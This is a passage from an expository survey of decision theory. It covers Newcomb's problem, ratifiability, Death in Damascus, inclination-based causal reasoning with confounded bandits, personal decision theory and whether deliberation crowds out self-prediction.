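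The model assumes that the correlation fades, and shows what happens if it fades almost completely. Huttegger accepts that the correlation might not fade for a player who thinks the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Even if it does fade, a player who had to choose while the gap was still 0.01 would take one box, because the conditional expectation of doing so would be $9,000 higher.

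### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed a test that doesn't require a model of deliberation. An option is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that the agent will finally choose it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. The value of an act b, on the supposition that the agent chooses a, is

U(b | a) = Σ P(K | a) V(b, K), summing over K,

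where each K is a state that her acts don't influence. Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every alternative b.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she chooses one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Supposing she chooses both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

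Only two-boxing is ratifiable. If she supposes that she will take one box, she should expect it to contain the million, but taking both boxes would then be worth $1,000 more.

U(a | a) is the ordinary conditional expectation of a. The test differs from evidential decision theory because it weights the states by P(K | a) even when evaluating an alternative b. To apply it, the agent has to know which states her acts don't influence. Skyrms points out that someone who knows this could maximise causal expected utility instead.

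Jeffrey hoped to avoid causal notions by distinguishing deciding on an act from performing it. A prisoner who has decided to confess can ask what she would learn about her partner if something stopped her from confessing. If she would learn nothing, confessing is ratifiable, because it is better for her whatever her partner does.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably stop the other too. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, works through it with prison sentences of four years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. Suppose the agent has decided to confess and expects that her partner has too. If she stayed silent after all, he probably would as well, so the value of silence is about −1 and that of confessing about −4. This makes silence ratifiable instead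 of confessing. Jeffrey came to accept that his test didn't give the answer he wanted in every case. Sobel doubts that anyone could describe such influences plausibly, since a stroke, for example, is unlikely to affect both prisoners or neither, but he thinks the test should handle any possible case.

Causal decision theorists also had a reason to adopt the test. In an example from Schwarz, an agent thinks a white box is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or $1, so opening it looks much better than opening a black box with a smaller prize. But a predictor has filled the boxes, and deciding to open the white box would be almost conclusive evidence that it contains $1 and that the black box contains $1,000. In the early 1980s, a popular response to cases like this was to add a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory.

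### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable option. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes a well-known example from Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. Death's appointment book, written weeks earlier from reliable predictions, had listed Aleppo.

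If the man knows about the book, deciding to flee gives him reason to think that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Deciding to stay gives him reason to think that Death will be in Damascus, which makes fleeing look better.

Khan uses a version in which an agent called Tereza would pay a small cost to flee:

| | If Death is in Aleppo | If Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
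| Tereza stays | 10 | 0 |
| Tereza flees | −1 | 9 |

Suppose that Death's predictions are right 99% of the time. If Tereza evaluates her options causally, their values change with her confidence that she will flee:

| Credence that she will flee | Credence that Death will be in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 6.96 | 2.04 |
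| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If she is 20% confident that she will flee, she has reason to become more confident, and if she is 70% confident, she has reason to become less so. She may swing back and forth if she makes large adjustments, but if she adjusts continuously she settles at about 45%, where neither option looks better. (Khan gives 47.4%, but these payoffs and 99% accuracy imply 44.9%.) She might then let a random device choose, unless Death could foresee this and punish it.

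Armendt thinks such deliberation is worthwhile because a rational choice should reflect everything the agent believes when she makes it. This also provides an answer to Egan's case of the button that kills psychopaths. With the figures used earlier, pressing looks worse than not pressing once the agent is more than about 9% confident that she is a psychopath, and leaning towards pressing could easily raise her confidence above that level.

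An evidentialist who doesn't deliberate any further would stay in Damascus. Staying has a conditional expectation of 0.1 and fleeing has one of −0.9, because she expects Death to find her either way and would rather not pay for the journey. Khan asks what happens if she deliberates as in Huttegger's model. Fleeing has the higher conditional expectation when

P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee) < 0.9,

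where "Aleppo" means that Death will be there. The two probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1. If they approach each other at the same rate, as Khan thinks plausible, the sum doesn't change and both end up at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she becomes certain that she will stay. But if Death is slightly worse at predicting people who flee, so that the second probability starts at 0.85, both end up at 0.43. Fleeing is then worth 4.7 and staying 4.3, so she becomes certain that she will flee.

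The evidentialist therefore reaches a firm decision that depends on her starting beliefs, while the causal deliberator remains undecided. Khan concludes that self-knowledge makes the two theories agree in Newcomb's problem, but does so here only under very special assumptions about how deliberation proceeds.

Part of this contrast comes from the two deliberators' different beliefs. The causal deliberator keeps treating her choice as evidence about Death, while the evidentialist gradually stops doing so. If the causal deliberator's conditional probabilities also converged on 0.5, she would stay in Damascus too.

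It is harder to see why anyone should end up with those beliefs. Tereza started out confident that Death could predict her and is now certain that she will stay, yet she is only 50% confident that Death will be in Damascus. A similar mismatch is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better whatever the player believes about the opaque box, but in Death in Damascus the mismatch determines what Tereza does.

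### Deliberating towards different beliefs

Sobel's Popcorn Problem also has no dominant option, and the two theories can lead the same person to opposite beliefs in it. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal sign whenever there is popcorn, and he is almost certain that he will go to the lobby only if the sign influences him.

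For an evidential decision theorist, going to the lobby would be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so going has the higher conditional expected utility. As he realises this, he becomes confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Even if his choice then stops being evidence, he still has a high credence in popcorn and wants to go. A causal decision theorist starts out nearly sure that there is no popcorn, so he stays in his seat.

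An evidentialist could reply that the man should notice why he is inclined to go. If the inclination came from a calculation, it isn't a sign that the subliminal message is working. But Sobel notes that the example works without the message if the manager is instead a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only for customers who will buy it. If the manager can also predict calculated decisions, an inclination that comes from a calculation is still evidence that there is popcorn.

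### How Newcomb's problem can escape the defence

The tickle defence works against a predictor who relies only on something the player can notice, such as an initial leaning towards one box. Stern observes that it fails if the predictor also forecasts whether she will act on that leaning. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people who lean towards one box and take only one, and about 99% of those who lean towards one box but take both. A player who has noticed this leaning still expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

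We can make the same stipulation about anything else the player knows about herself, as long as some people who match her self-description take one box and others take both. The predictor can then be 99% reliable about each group. Eells could answer that a complete description of a rational agent's beliefs and desires leaves only one act possible. But then the other act has probability zero, and its conditional expectation is undefined. Skyrms makes a similar point about the moment of choice, when the agent is certain of what she will do. She may gain enough self-knowledge to screen off her act only after she has decided.

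A player who is certain that the predictor is right gives zero credence to taking both boxes and finding the million. Skyrms shows that if deliberation alone could raise a credence of zero, someone could buy a bet from her for nothing and later sell it back to her at a profit. So if her credences are to stay coherent, the conditional expectations must remain at $1,000,000 and $1,000 for as long as she might still choose either option.

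Huttegger thinks the theories conflict only when the agent doubts that she is acting "with integrity", that is, choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. This describes someone who suspects that hidden urges influence her choices well, but it seems to fit less well when a predictor has worked out in advance how the agent will reason. She could choose entirely for her own reasons, but until she had finished reasoning, each option would still be evidence about what the predictor had foreseen.

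## Using one's own inclination as evidence

Before an agent acts, she often notices that she is drawn to one of her options. Her inclination may be evidence about a hidden common cause, and she can use this evidence while still treating her final act as an intervention. To do so, she calculates the expected utility of doing a for someone who was inclined to do a′, written

E[U_a | inclined to a′].

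Call this the intention-specific expectation. If g is the state of the common cause, the probability of an outcome y is

P(y_a | inclined to a′) = Σ P(y | a, g) P(g | a′), summing over g.

This formula differs from the ones for conditioning and intervening only in its weights. The weights are P(g | a′), which reflect her inclination and stay the same whichever act she considers. Using them assumes that people ordinarily do what they are inclined to do, so that we can use statistics about acts to learn what inclinations are evidence of.

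With the earlier figures for the smoking lesion, the results are:

| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to smoke | −17.5 | −27.5 |
| Inclined to abstain | 2.4 | −7.6 |

Someone who follows her inclination is like the people in the statistics, so −17.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining are the ordinary conditional expectations. Averaging each column over the 32% of people inclined to smoke and the 68% inclined to abstain gives the interventional expectations, −4 for smoking and −14 for abstaining. Smoking is better by 10 whichever inclination she has, as it was for the agent whose urge screened off the lesion.

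The calculation resembles Skyrms's version of the ratifiability test, which also evaluates one act using the evidence that another act would provide. Skyrms's agent supposes that she will finally choose an act, whereas this agent starts from an inclination she actually has.

Statisticians and economists use the same quantity, which they call the "effect of treatment on the treated", to ask whether a treatment helped the people who chose it. It is the difference between how those people fared and how they would have fared without the treatment. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, credit the idea to work by Heckman and Robb in the mid-1980s.

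### Pearl's two schools

Knowing one's inclination doesn't change what to do about smoking, because smoking is better for everyone in that problem. It can matter a great deal when different people would benefit from different acts. In an example of Pearl's, a trial assigns 100 students at random to school A and 100 to school B. Another 200 students choose for themselves, and 100 pick each school. After a year, they all take the same exam:

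| | Passed at A | Passed at B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the school themselves | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Went there by random assignment | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

One possible explanation, Pearl suggests, is that school A neglects mathematics and school B neglects history, but the exam tests both. Students choose the school that suits their strengths, so those who are good at history go to A and never learn the mathematics they need. Random assignment sends half the students to the school that teaches their weaker subject.

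If passing has utility 1 and failing 0, the conditional expected utility is 0 for both schools and the interventional expected utility is 0.5 for both, so neither calculation gives a student a reason to prefer one school.

Her inclination does. Half of the students who chose freely picked A, so about half of those assigned to B would have picked A too. The pass rate at B is therefore an average over two equal groups:

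P(pass at B) = 0.5 × P(pass at B | inclined to A) + 0.5 × P(pass at B | inclined to B).

The left-hand side is 0.5, from the trial. The last probability is 0, because everyone who chose B failed there. So

P(pass at B | inclined to A) = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.

A student who is about to choose either A or B would certainly pass at the other.

This subtraction works only with two options. Suppose there were three equally popular schools, everyone who chose B failed there, and a third of the students randomly assigned to B passed. The pass rates at B for students inclined to A and students inclined to C would then add up to 1, but the data would not show what each rate was. The calculation also assumes that random assignment has no effect of its own, such as making students work harder.

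### Whether the student should keep switching

A student who is about to choose A and knows these results has good reason to choose B. But once she settles on B, she seems to be one of the students who choose B, all of whom fail there and would have passed at A. So she has reason to switch back to A, and then to B again. Pearl says that free will becomes a curse here, since tossing a coin would at least give her a 50% chance of passing.

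Pearl answers that a student who reasons from the results may no longer be comparable with the students in the study, who chose without knowing the results. If so, the results don't show that she would fail at B. A student who ignores the results because he thinks he is special may still be comparable, and other people can predict that he will fail. But he doesn't face the dilemma, because he doesn't believe the prediction. Pearl concludes that a student who is about to choose A should switch to B, but that once she has noticed that her choices seem futile, we may not be able to tell from the data what she should do.

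This last step seems too cautious. The student knows she is now leaning towards B, but she also remembers being drawn to A at first, for the same kinds of reasons as the students in the study. If Pearl's explanation is right, she is good at history and needs to learn mathematics, and reading the exam results hasn't changed that. She should go to B without reconsidering, because her new leaning comes from the results and not from her strengths, so it isn't evidence that she is good at mathematics.

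The right answer depends on why the students failed. Suppose a reliable predictor foresees each student's final choice, however she reaches it, and sets her an exam on whatever that school neglects. Switching would then be useless, and she would be in a similar position to the man who met Death in Damascus. Pearl rules this out by assuming that nature is neutral and isn't trying to outwit anyone. We can't rule it out from the exam results alone, because they would look the same in both cases.

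Someone who reads the results before she has any preference has no inclination to use as evidence, so she must work out which school she would have picked if she hadn't read them.

### Slot machines that exploit inclinations

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) bases a learning rule on the intention-specific expectation. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options and has to learn how much reward each one tends to give.

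Their example is a casino with two machines. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights on the machines blink half of the time. Together, these two facts determine which machine a gambler is drawn to, although the gamblers don't realise it. The casino does, and sets the chances of winning accordingly:

| | Gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
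|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights steady | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All four situations are equally likely, so gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of 30%. Inspectors test this by paying gamblers to play a machine chosen at random, and find that both machines pay out 30% of the time.

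As with the schools, neither set of figures favours one option, but together they show which to choose. A gambler drawn to machine 1 wins 15% of the time if she plays it. Machine 2 pays out 30% of the time across both groups and 15% of the time for those drawn to it, so it must pay out 45% of the time for her. Likewise, a gambler drawn to machine 2 would win 45% of the time on machine 1. Each should therefore play the machine she isn't drawn to. Even a gambler who could see all the hidden facts would do no better, because the better machine in every row is the one that doesn't attract her.

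Bareinboim and colleagues call their rule the regret decision criterion. It recommends the act with the highest expected payout given the player's inclination. They propose estimating those payouts by stopping each player just before she acts, recording what she was about to do, and then assigning her an option at random. This method works with any number of options, unlike the subtraction.

Another set of payout rates makes all three quantities disagree:

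| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Played by people drawn to it | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Played by people assigned at random | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Played by people drawn to the other machine | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The conditional expectation is higher for machine 1, and the interventional expectation is higher for machine 2. But a gambler does better by switching away from whichever machine she is drawn to. This raises her chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.60 if she is drawn to machine 1, and from 0.15 to 0.30 if she is drawn to machine 2. Always switching wins 45% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always playing machine 2.

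Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays with each set of rates and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. The figures below are average losses relative to a player who knows the hidden facts:

| | Equal machines | Unequal machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
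| Uses the inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Uses the inclination and records of ordinary play | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the inclination at all. The player can learn from records of ordinary play what happens when she follows her inclination, but she still has to learn by trial what happens when she goes against it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that, when there are only two options, data from a randomised trial could be used to identify the results of going against her inclination separately.

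### Whether this is a third decision theory

The casino need not count against maximising either conditional or interventional expectation, because both calculations are supposed to use everything the agent knows. A gambler who has noticed her inclination knows more than the inspectors do. If she includes it in the interventional calculation, her expectation is 0.45 for switching and 0.15 for staying. Including it in the conditional calculation gives the same figures, as long as nothing else about the hidden facts influences whether she follows her inclination, because her final act then gives her no further evidence about them.

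On this view, the intention-specific expectation is just the interventional expectation of a better-informed agent. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) similarly describes the regret decision criterion as choosing the best act given the person's inclination.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat an agent's inclination as the act she would have performed if nothing had intervened, rather than as one more background fact. An ordinary randomised experiment replaces that act with an assigned one and doesn't record what it would have been. This is a good reason to design experiments differently, but it doesn't show that an agent who already knows her inclination needs a new theory of rational choice.

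They rename the rule the "counterfactual decision criterion" and prove that the best policy that uses inclinations is never worse than the best policy that ignores them. The reason is that choosing the best act for each inclination can't do worse on average than choosing one act for everybody:

Σ P(a′) max E[U_a | inclined to a′] ≥ max Σ P(a′) E[U_a | inclined to a′] = max E[U | do(a)],

where each sum is over the inclinations a′ and each maximum is over the acts a. The two sides are equal if no hidden common cause links the inclination with the outcome. They can also be equal when there is one, as in the smoking-lesion problem, where smoking is best for everyone. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, gives graphical conditions for the two kinds of policy to do equally well.

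People often change their minds while deliberating, so it isn't obvious which inclination to use. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use the last one, which the agent was about to act on when the experimenter stopped her. That would put Pearl's student back in the loop, because her last inclination, after studying the results, is to choose B.

The last inclination is a reliable guide only if it arises in the same way as the inclinations in the data. In the simulations it does, because a fixed equation produces the gambler's inclinations however much she learns. A real gambler who discovered that switching pays might start to feel drawn to the better machine straight away. If she then switched out of habit, she would again win 15% of the time.

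It may also be hard to collect the data. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical, and proposes learning instead from whether patients follow the treatment they are assigned. Where experimenters can intercept choices, however, they can measure a counterfactual quantity that many researchers had thought unobservable. Raghavan and Bareinboim ask which other counterfactual quantities physical experiments can measure directly in *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), and study what else can be inferred from such measurements in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026). Park and Lee extend the bandit method to more complicated interventions, but warn that a counterfactual can be mathematically defined even if nobody can carry out the corresponding experiment.

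### Personal decision theory

An inclination is only one clue to how an agent differs from other people. In June 2026 Sjölander proposed "personal decision theory", under which each agent should maximise her own counterfactual utility rather than the average for her population.

Sjölander represents an agent by ε, a complete list of the background factors that determine everything about her in the model. U(a) is the utility of an agent drawn at random if an intervention sets her act to a, and U(a, ε) is the utility of the particular agent ε under the same intervention. Each agent has a subjective model m of her situation, and the theories tell her to choose the act a that maximises:

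| Theory | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Evidential | E(U \| A = a; m) |
| Causal | E(U(a); m) |
| Personal | E(U(a, ε) \| ε; m) |

If the agent's model is correct, her personal expectation for an action a is the utility she would actually get from doing it. The conditional and interventional expectations are then equal, because a would give her the same utility whether she chose it or someone else made her do it.

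To compare the theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could impose a decision theory d on a whole population, perhaps through education. The performance of d is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result from imposing it. This measure applies to every theory in the same way, whereas E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)) evaluate acts, and each would favour the theory that maximises it.

Sjölander assumes that each theory's followers have correct models of the quantity their theory tells them to maximise, and that a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under the first assumption, evidential and causal decision theory each recommend a single act to everyone. If the second also holds, causal decision theory performs at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including evidential decision theory. In the smoking-lesion problem, for example, average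 utility is higher by 10 if the policy-maker imposes causal decision theory.

Personal decision theory performs at least as well as any other theory, since each agent picks the act that is in fact best for her. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining is better for the other 40%, and each person gets utility 1 from her better option and 0 from the other. Under causal decision theory, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, compared with 1 under personal decision theory.

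The comparison is rather one-sided, however, because the followers of personal decision theory know exactly how each act would turn out for them, while the others know only population averages. In the casino, a player with a correct personal model would know which machine was about to pay. If the machines pay out independently once the hidden facts are fixed, she would win 53.5% of the time, compared with at most 45% for a player who knew only those facts.

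Without such knowledge, personal decision theory can do badly. The students in Pearl's example who chose their own schools may well have been trying to do what was best for themselves, but they misjudged how well each school would prepare them, and all failed. Half would have passed if everyone had been sent to the same school.

Real data often leave much uncertain about individuals. *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) calculates limits on the share of people who would recover with a treatment but not without it. If a trial shows only that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, this share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If, outside the trial, half of people choose the treatment and half decline it, and half of each group recovers, the share must be exactly 50%, and the treatment harms nobody. But if the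 trial shows no average effect, the same information about free choices leaves a range from 0% to 50%.

It is also doubtful that personal decision theory is a new rival to causal decision theory. Sjölander suspects that some authors already had the individual interpretation in mind, but found no clear statement of it. But in Lewis's and Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory, the agent uses her own credences, which should reflect everything she knows about herself. If she learned that smoking would be bad for her in particular, she wouldn't smoke just because it was good for most people.

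### Imposing a theory on Newcomb's players

In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander allows the prediction to depend on the player's decision theory, which might show in her body language or neural activity. Her theory then affects how much money she gets other than through her act, which violates the second assumption. Personal decision theory is therefore not guaranteed to do best. Like causal decision theory, it recommends two-boxing because the player's act doesn't affect the prediction.

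Let x be the smaller prize and z the larger. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing causal instead of evidential decision theory would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. The causal theory gains x for each player and loses zΔ on average, so it performs better if

Δ < x/z,

which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. The personal theory performs exactly as well as the causal one.

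An evidentialist takes one box when the correlation between choices and predictions is above the same threshold, but Δ measures a causal effect and can differ greatly from that correlation. Suppose the predictor relies only on age and education, and is 99% accurate because these correlate with people's decision theories. Teaching everyone a new theory wouldn't change their age or education, so Δ would be 0 and two-boxing would earn each player $1,000 more. If the predictor could instead detect the new theory and remained 99% accurate, Δ would be 0.98, and players would average $990,000 under evidential decision theory and $11,000 under causal decision theory.

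A theory that leaves some choices to chance could do better still. If the predictor always predicted the more likely act, players who took both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and average $1,000,490.

Sjölander's measure gives a clear answer about which theory a policy-maker should teach. As with the argument from riches, that is a different question from what a player should do once the prediction has been made. The policy-maker intervenes on the theory people follow, which is only one of several possible targets.

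## Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own choice

Someone who notices which way she is leaning can usually guess what she will do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought she shouldn't assign probabilities to her options while she is still deciding. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, she can't use the usual definition of conditional credence, P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a), because she has no credence P(a) to divide by.

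The thesis applies only to the choice an agent is making now, so she can still predict other people's choices and her own future ones. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, she must regard every option as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain which one she will choose. On the strong version, she can be certain that she will choose one of them but should assign no probability to any particular option.

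*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives an example that makes the thesis attractive. A friend who has received a windfall tells you that he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for the money, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He seems to be speculating about something that is up to him. His prediction may still be accurate, so the example shows that his attitude is odd but doesn't show that he can't have a credence about what he will do.

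### Bets on one's own act

Levi's main argument starts from how philosophers measure credence. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by the bets a person would accept. If she would pay up to $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) shows that an agent's credence cannot be inferred from the price she would pay for a bet on an act she is deciding whether to perform. Suppose studying tonight is worth 10 to a student and going out is worth 4, and someone offers her a bet that pays 20 if she goes out. Going out with the bet is worth 24 minus its price, which is better than studying if the price is below 14. By this method, her credence that she will go out is 14/20 = 0.7. But if the bet paid 100, she would pay up to 94 for it, which would suggest a credence of 0.94. She would also pay almost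 the full prize for a bet that she will study, which would suggest she is nearly certain to study. The bet rewards her for an act she can choose to perform, so the price she would pay reflects her preferences rather than her credence.

Levi focuses on the bet that she will study. If her willingness to pay the full prize for it measured her credence, she would be certain that she will study. By the weak thesis, going out would then no longer be one of her options. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so a rational agent's only options would be those she already considers best, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own options.

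The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the argument only weakens the link between credences and bets. If offering someone a bet changes how likely she is to act, her response can't measure the credence she had before the offer. James Joyce similarly thinks that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. In the same way, a small cup of cold water has a temperature even though a hot thermometer gives a misleading reading of it.

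Levi accepts that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. The argument therefore does not rule out credences that are revealed in other ways, such as by how surprised the student would be to find herself going out.

### Whether such credences would be idle

Levi and Spohn also argue that an agent's credences about her own choice would play no part in making it. An act's expected utility depends on how likely various outcomes are if she performs it, not on how likely she is to perform it. Joyce agrees that it is always a mistake to reason "I will probably do this, so I should", but thinks the credences help to explain how decisions lead to acts. An agent who regards an act as under her control is certain that she will do it if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides not to. Joyce thinks she can't have these conditional credences without also having unconditional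 ones.

Some calculations in causal decision theory use the agent's credences about her own act. In Death in Damascus, the value of fleeing depends on how likely Death is to be in Aleppo, which depends on how likely the man thinks he is to flee. Gallow's soldier should buy armour only if she is more than 20% confident that she will. Levi would count such examples against causal decision theory, which he believes the thesis calls into question. But the idleness argument then assumes that the theories which use these credences are wrong, which makes it less useful as an independent reason to accept the thesis.

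In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek argues against the thesis. One of his objections is that the thesis makes credences vanish and reappear. Suppose you are 50% confident at noon that you will drink red wine with dinner. On Levi's view, you lose this credence when you start to choose a wine, and you gain a new one when you have chosen. But on the standard Bayesian view, credences should change only in response to evidence.

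Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. A detective is 75% confident before lunch that the butler is guilty. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking about it. Saying that afternoon that she is 75% confident would be misleading, even though she hasn't yet reached a new view. This seems right, but the detective's gap begins when she learns something, whereas someone choosing a wine may have learned nothing. Liu and Price therefore also look for something special about deliberation.

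### What the two expectations require

Even if an agent has no credence that she will perform an act, she may have credences conditional on it. Ramsey thought it was evidently possible to have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having a definite degree of belief in the other. For example, a student can be 90% confident that she will pass if she studies while having no view about whether she will study. The formula for conditional expectation,

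E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) U(a, s),

doesn't contain P(a). It survives the thesis if we treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Levi accepts theories of this kind but rejects Jeffrey's, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's present options.

The interventional expectation is harder to preserve, because it weights the states of a common cause by the agent's unconditional credences. If she has two options, a and b, the probability calculus requires that

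P(g) = P(g | a) P(a) + P(g | b) (1 − P(a)).

In the smoking-lesion problem, P(lesion) is 0.2, P(lesion | smoke) is 0.5 and P(lesion | abstain) is about 0.059. By the law of total probability, an agent with these three credences is committed to a credence of 0.32 that she will smoke.

If she can't have that credence, she has to give up at least one of the others. She might have no credence in the lesion, but then she can't use the adjustment formula to calculate an interventional expectation. Or she might regard the lesion as equally likely whether she smokes or abstains. The equation then holds for any value of P(smoke), and the conditional and interventional expectations are the same.

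Levi applies similar reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the player knows how often people choose one box when the predictor expects them to, and how often they do when it doesn't. To work out how likely each prediction is given her choice, she also needs a credence in each prediction. Those credences and the frequencies together imply a credence about what she will choose. Levi concludes that if the thesis is true, this isn't a proper decision problem.

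A player could avoid that calculation if someone told her that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. But then she couldn't have any credence that the million is in the box, because it would commit her to a credence about her own choice. If her credence were 0.696, for example, she would be committed to being 70% confident of taking one box. It would be strange if she couldn't have a view about what is in a box just because she is deciding whether to take another one as well.

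Hájek makes the same objection with an example in which he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. He believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq, so according to the thesis, he can't have a credence that she will be worried.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist with no credence about whether the opaque box contains the million can still take both boxes, because doing so is better by $1,000 whatever the box contains. She cannot reason this way in Death in Damascus, where the better option depends on where Death is.

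### Beliefs that make themselves true

In 1989 the philosopher David Velleman offered a different explanation of what is special about an agent's view of her next act. Holding some beliefs helps to make them true. Suppose a woman orders tea nine times out of ten, but would order coffee if she believed she was about to. If she adopts that belief, it will be true and she will have good evidence for it, and the same goes for the belief that she is about to order tea. Her past orders don't oblige her to hold either belief, and Velleman calls this epistemic freedom.

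On Joyce's account of deliberation, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on an option as it comes to look better. She has made her decision once she is certain. Her growing confidence helps to bring about the decision, so it is not wishful thinking, as it would be if she were predicting the weather. Joyce rejects the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction because, on his account, making a decision consists partly in coming to predict it.

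Epistemic freedom requires more than a belief that would be true once adopted. The agent must also be able to adopt either belief while she deliberates. Liu and Price show why the first condition isn't enough by imagining a coin with a sentence on each face stating that the coin landed with that face up. Whichever sentence lands face up is bound to be true, but we can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land.

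Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, argues that the theory assumes this ability. Being entitled to believe that she will order coffee doesn't help the woman unless she can come to believe it. If she can choose to believe it, that ability already explains her freedom, and the point about justification adds nothing. In Joyce's model, the woman's confidence depends on which drink she thinks is better, so she doesn't choose it arbitrarily. This partly answers the objection, but it makes her freedom depend on how her reasons influence her rather than on what the evidence permits.

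In his later work, Jeffrey argued that Newcomb's problem isn't a real decision, because the player has so much evidence connecting her choice with the prediction that she can't see herself as choosing freely. Joyce used epistemic freedom to reply in 2007. He argued that the player can create new evidence about what she will do by making up her mind, and that this evidence outweighs everything she knew before. He concluded that she faces a real decision, which he regards as a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

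Joyce's principle is that a deliberating agent may ignore her existing evidence about what she will do. Her choice may still be evidence about the past. Suppose a Newcomb player is at first 30% confident that she will take one box, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Her credence that the million is there is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304. If she then makes herself 90% confident of taking one box, it rises to 0.892. Her expected payoff conditional on taking one box remains $990,000, and conditional on taking both it remains $11,000. Conditional and interventional expected utility still disagree, even though she has been free to ignore her past habits.

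### Finding out and making true

The two calculations agree only if her choice has evidential autonomy, which means that for her it is not evidence about anything already settled. Ramsey suggested something like this in 1929. He held that a person's present decision is, for her, irrelevant to any past event, although other people, and she herself later, can treat it as a sign of the past. Price wrote in 1993 that agents treat free actions as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects".

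Liu and Price interpret Ramsey as distinguishing between finding out whether something is true and making it true. Ramsey said that whether one will perform an act one is considering is not an "intellectual problem". On Liu and Price's reading, Ramsey and Joyce largely agree about deliberation. Both think an agent learns what she will do by deciding, and that her earlier evidence doesn't constrain the decision. The two differ mainly about whether to call an intention a kind of belief.

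Liu and Price's explanation draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look out of the window instead of examining your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally consider what would be worth doing. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought transparency.

Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. For someone who is still making up his mind, the second question just repeats the first. His phone might predict his order from his past behaviour, but the phone doesn't decide what he eats. They make the same point in reply to Hájek's objection that an agent usually has better evidence about her choice than onlookers do. Her special source of knowledge is the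 deliberation itself, so she can't use it to predict the outcome before she has deliberated.

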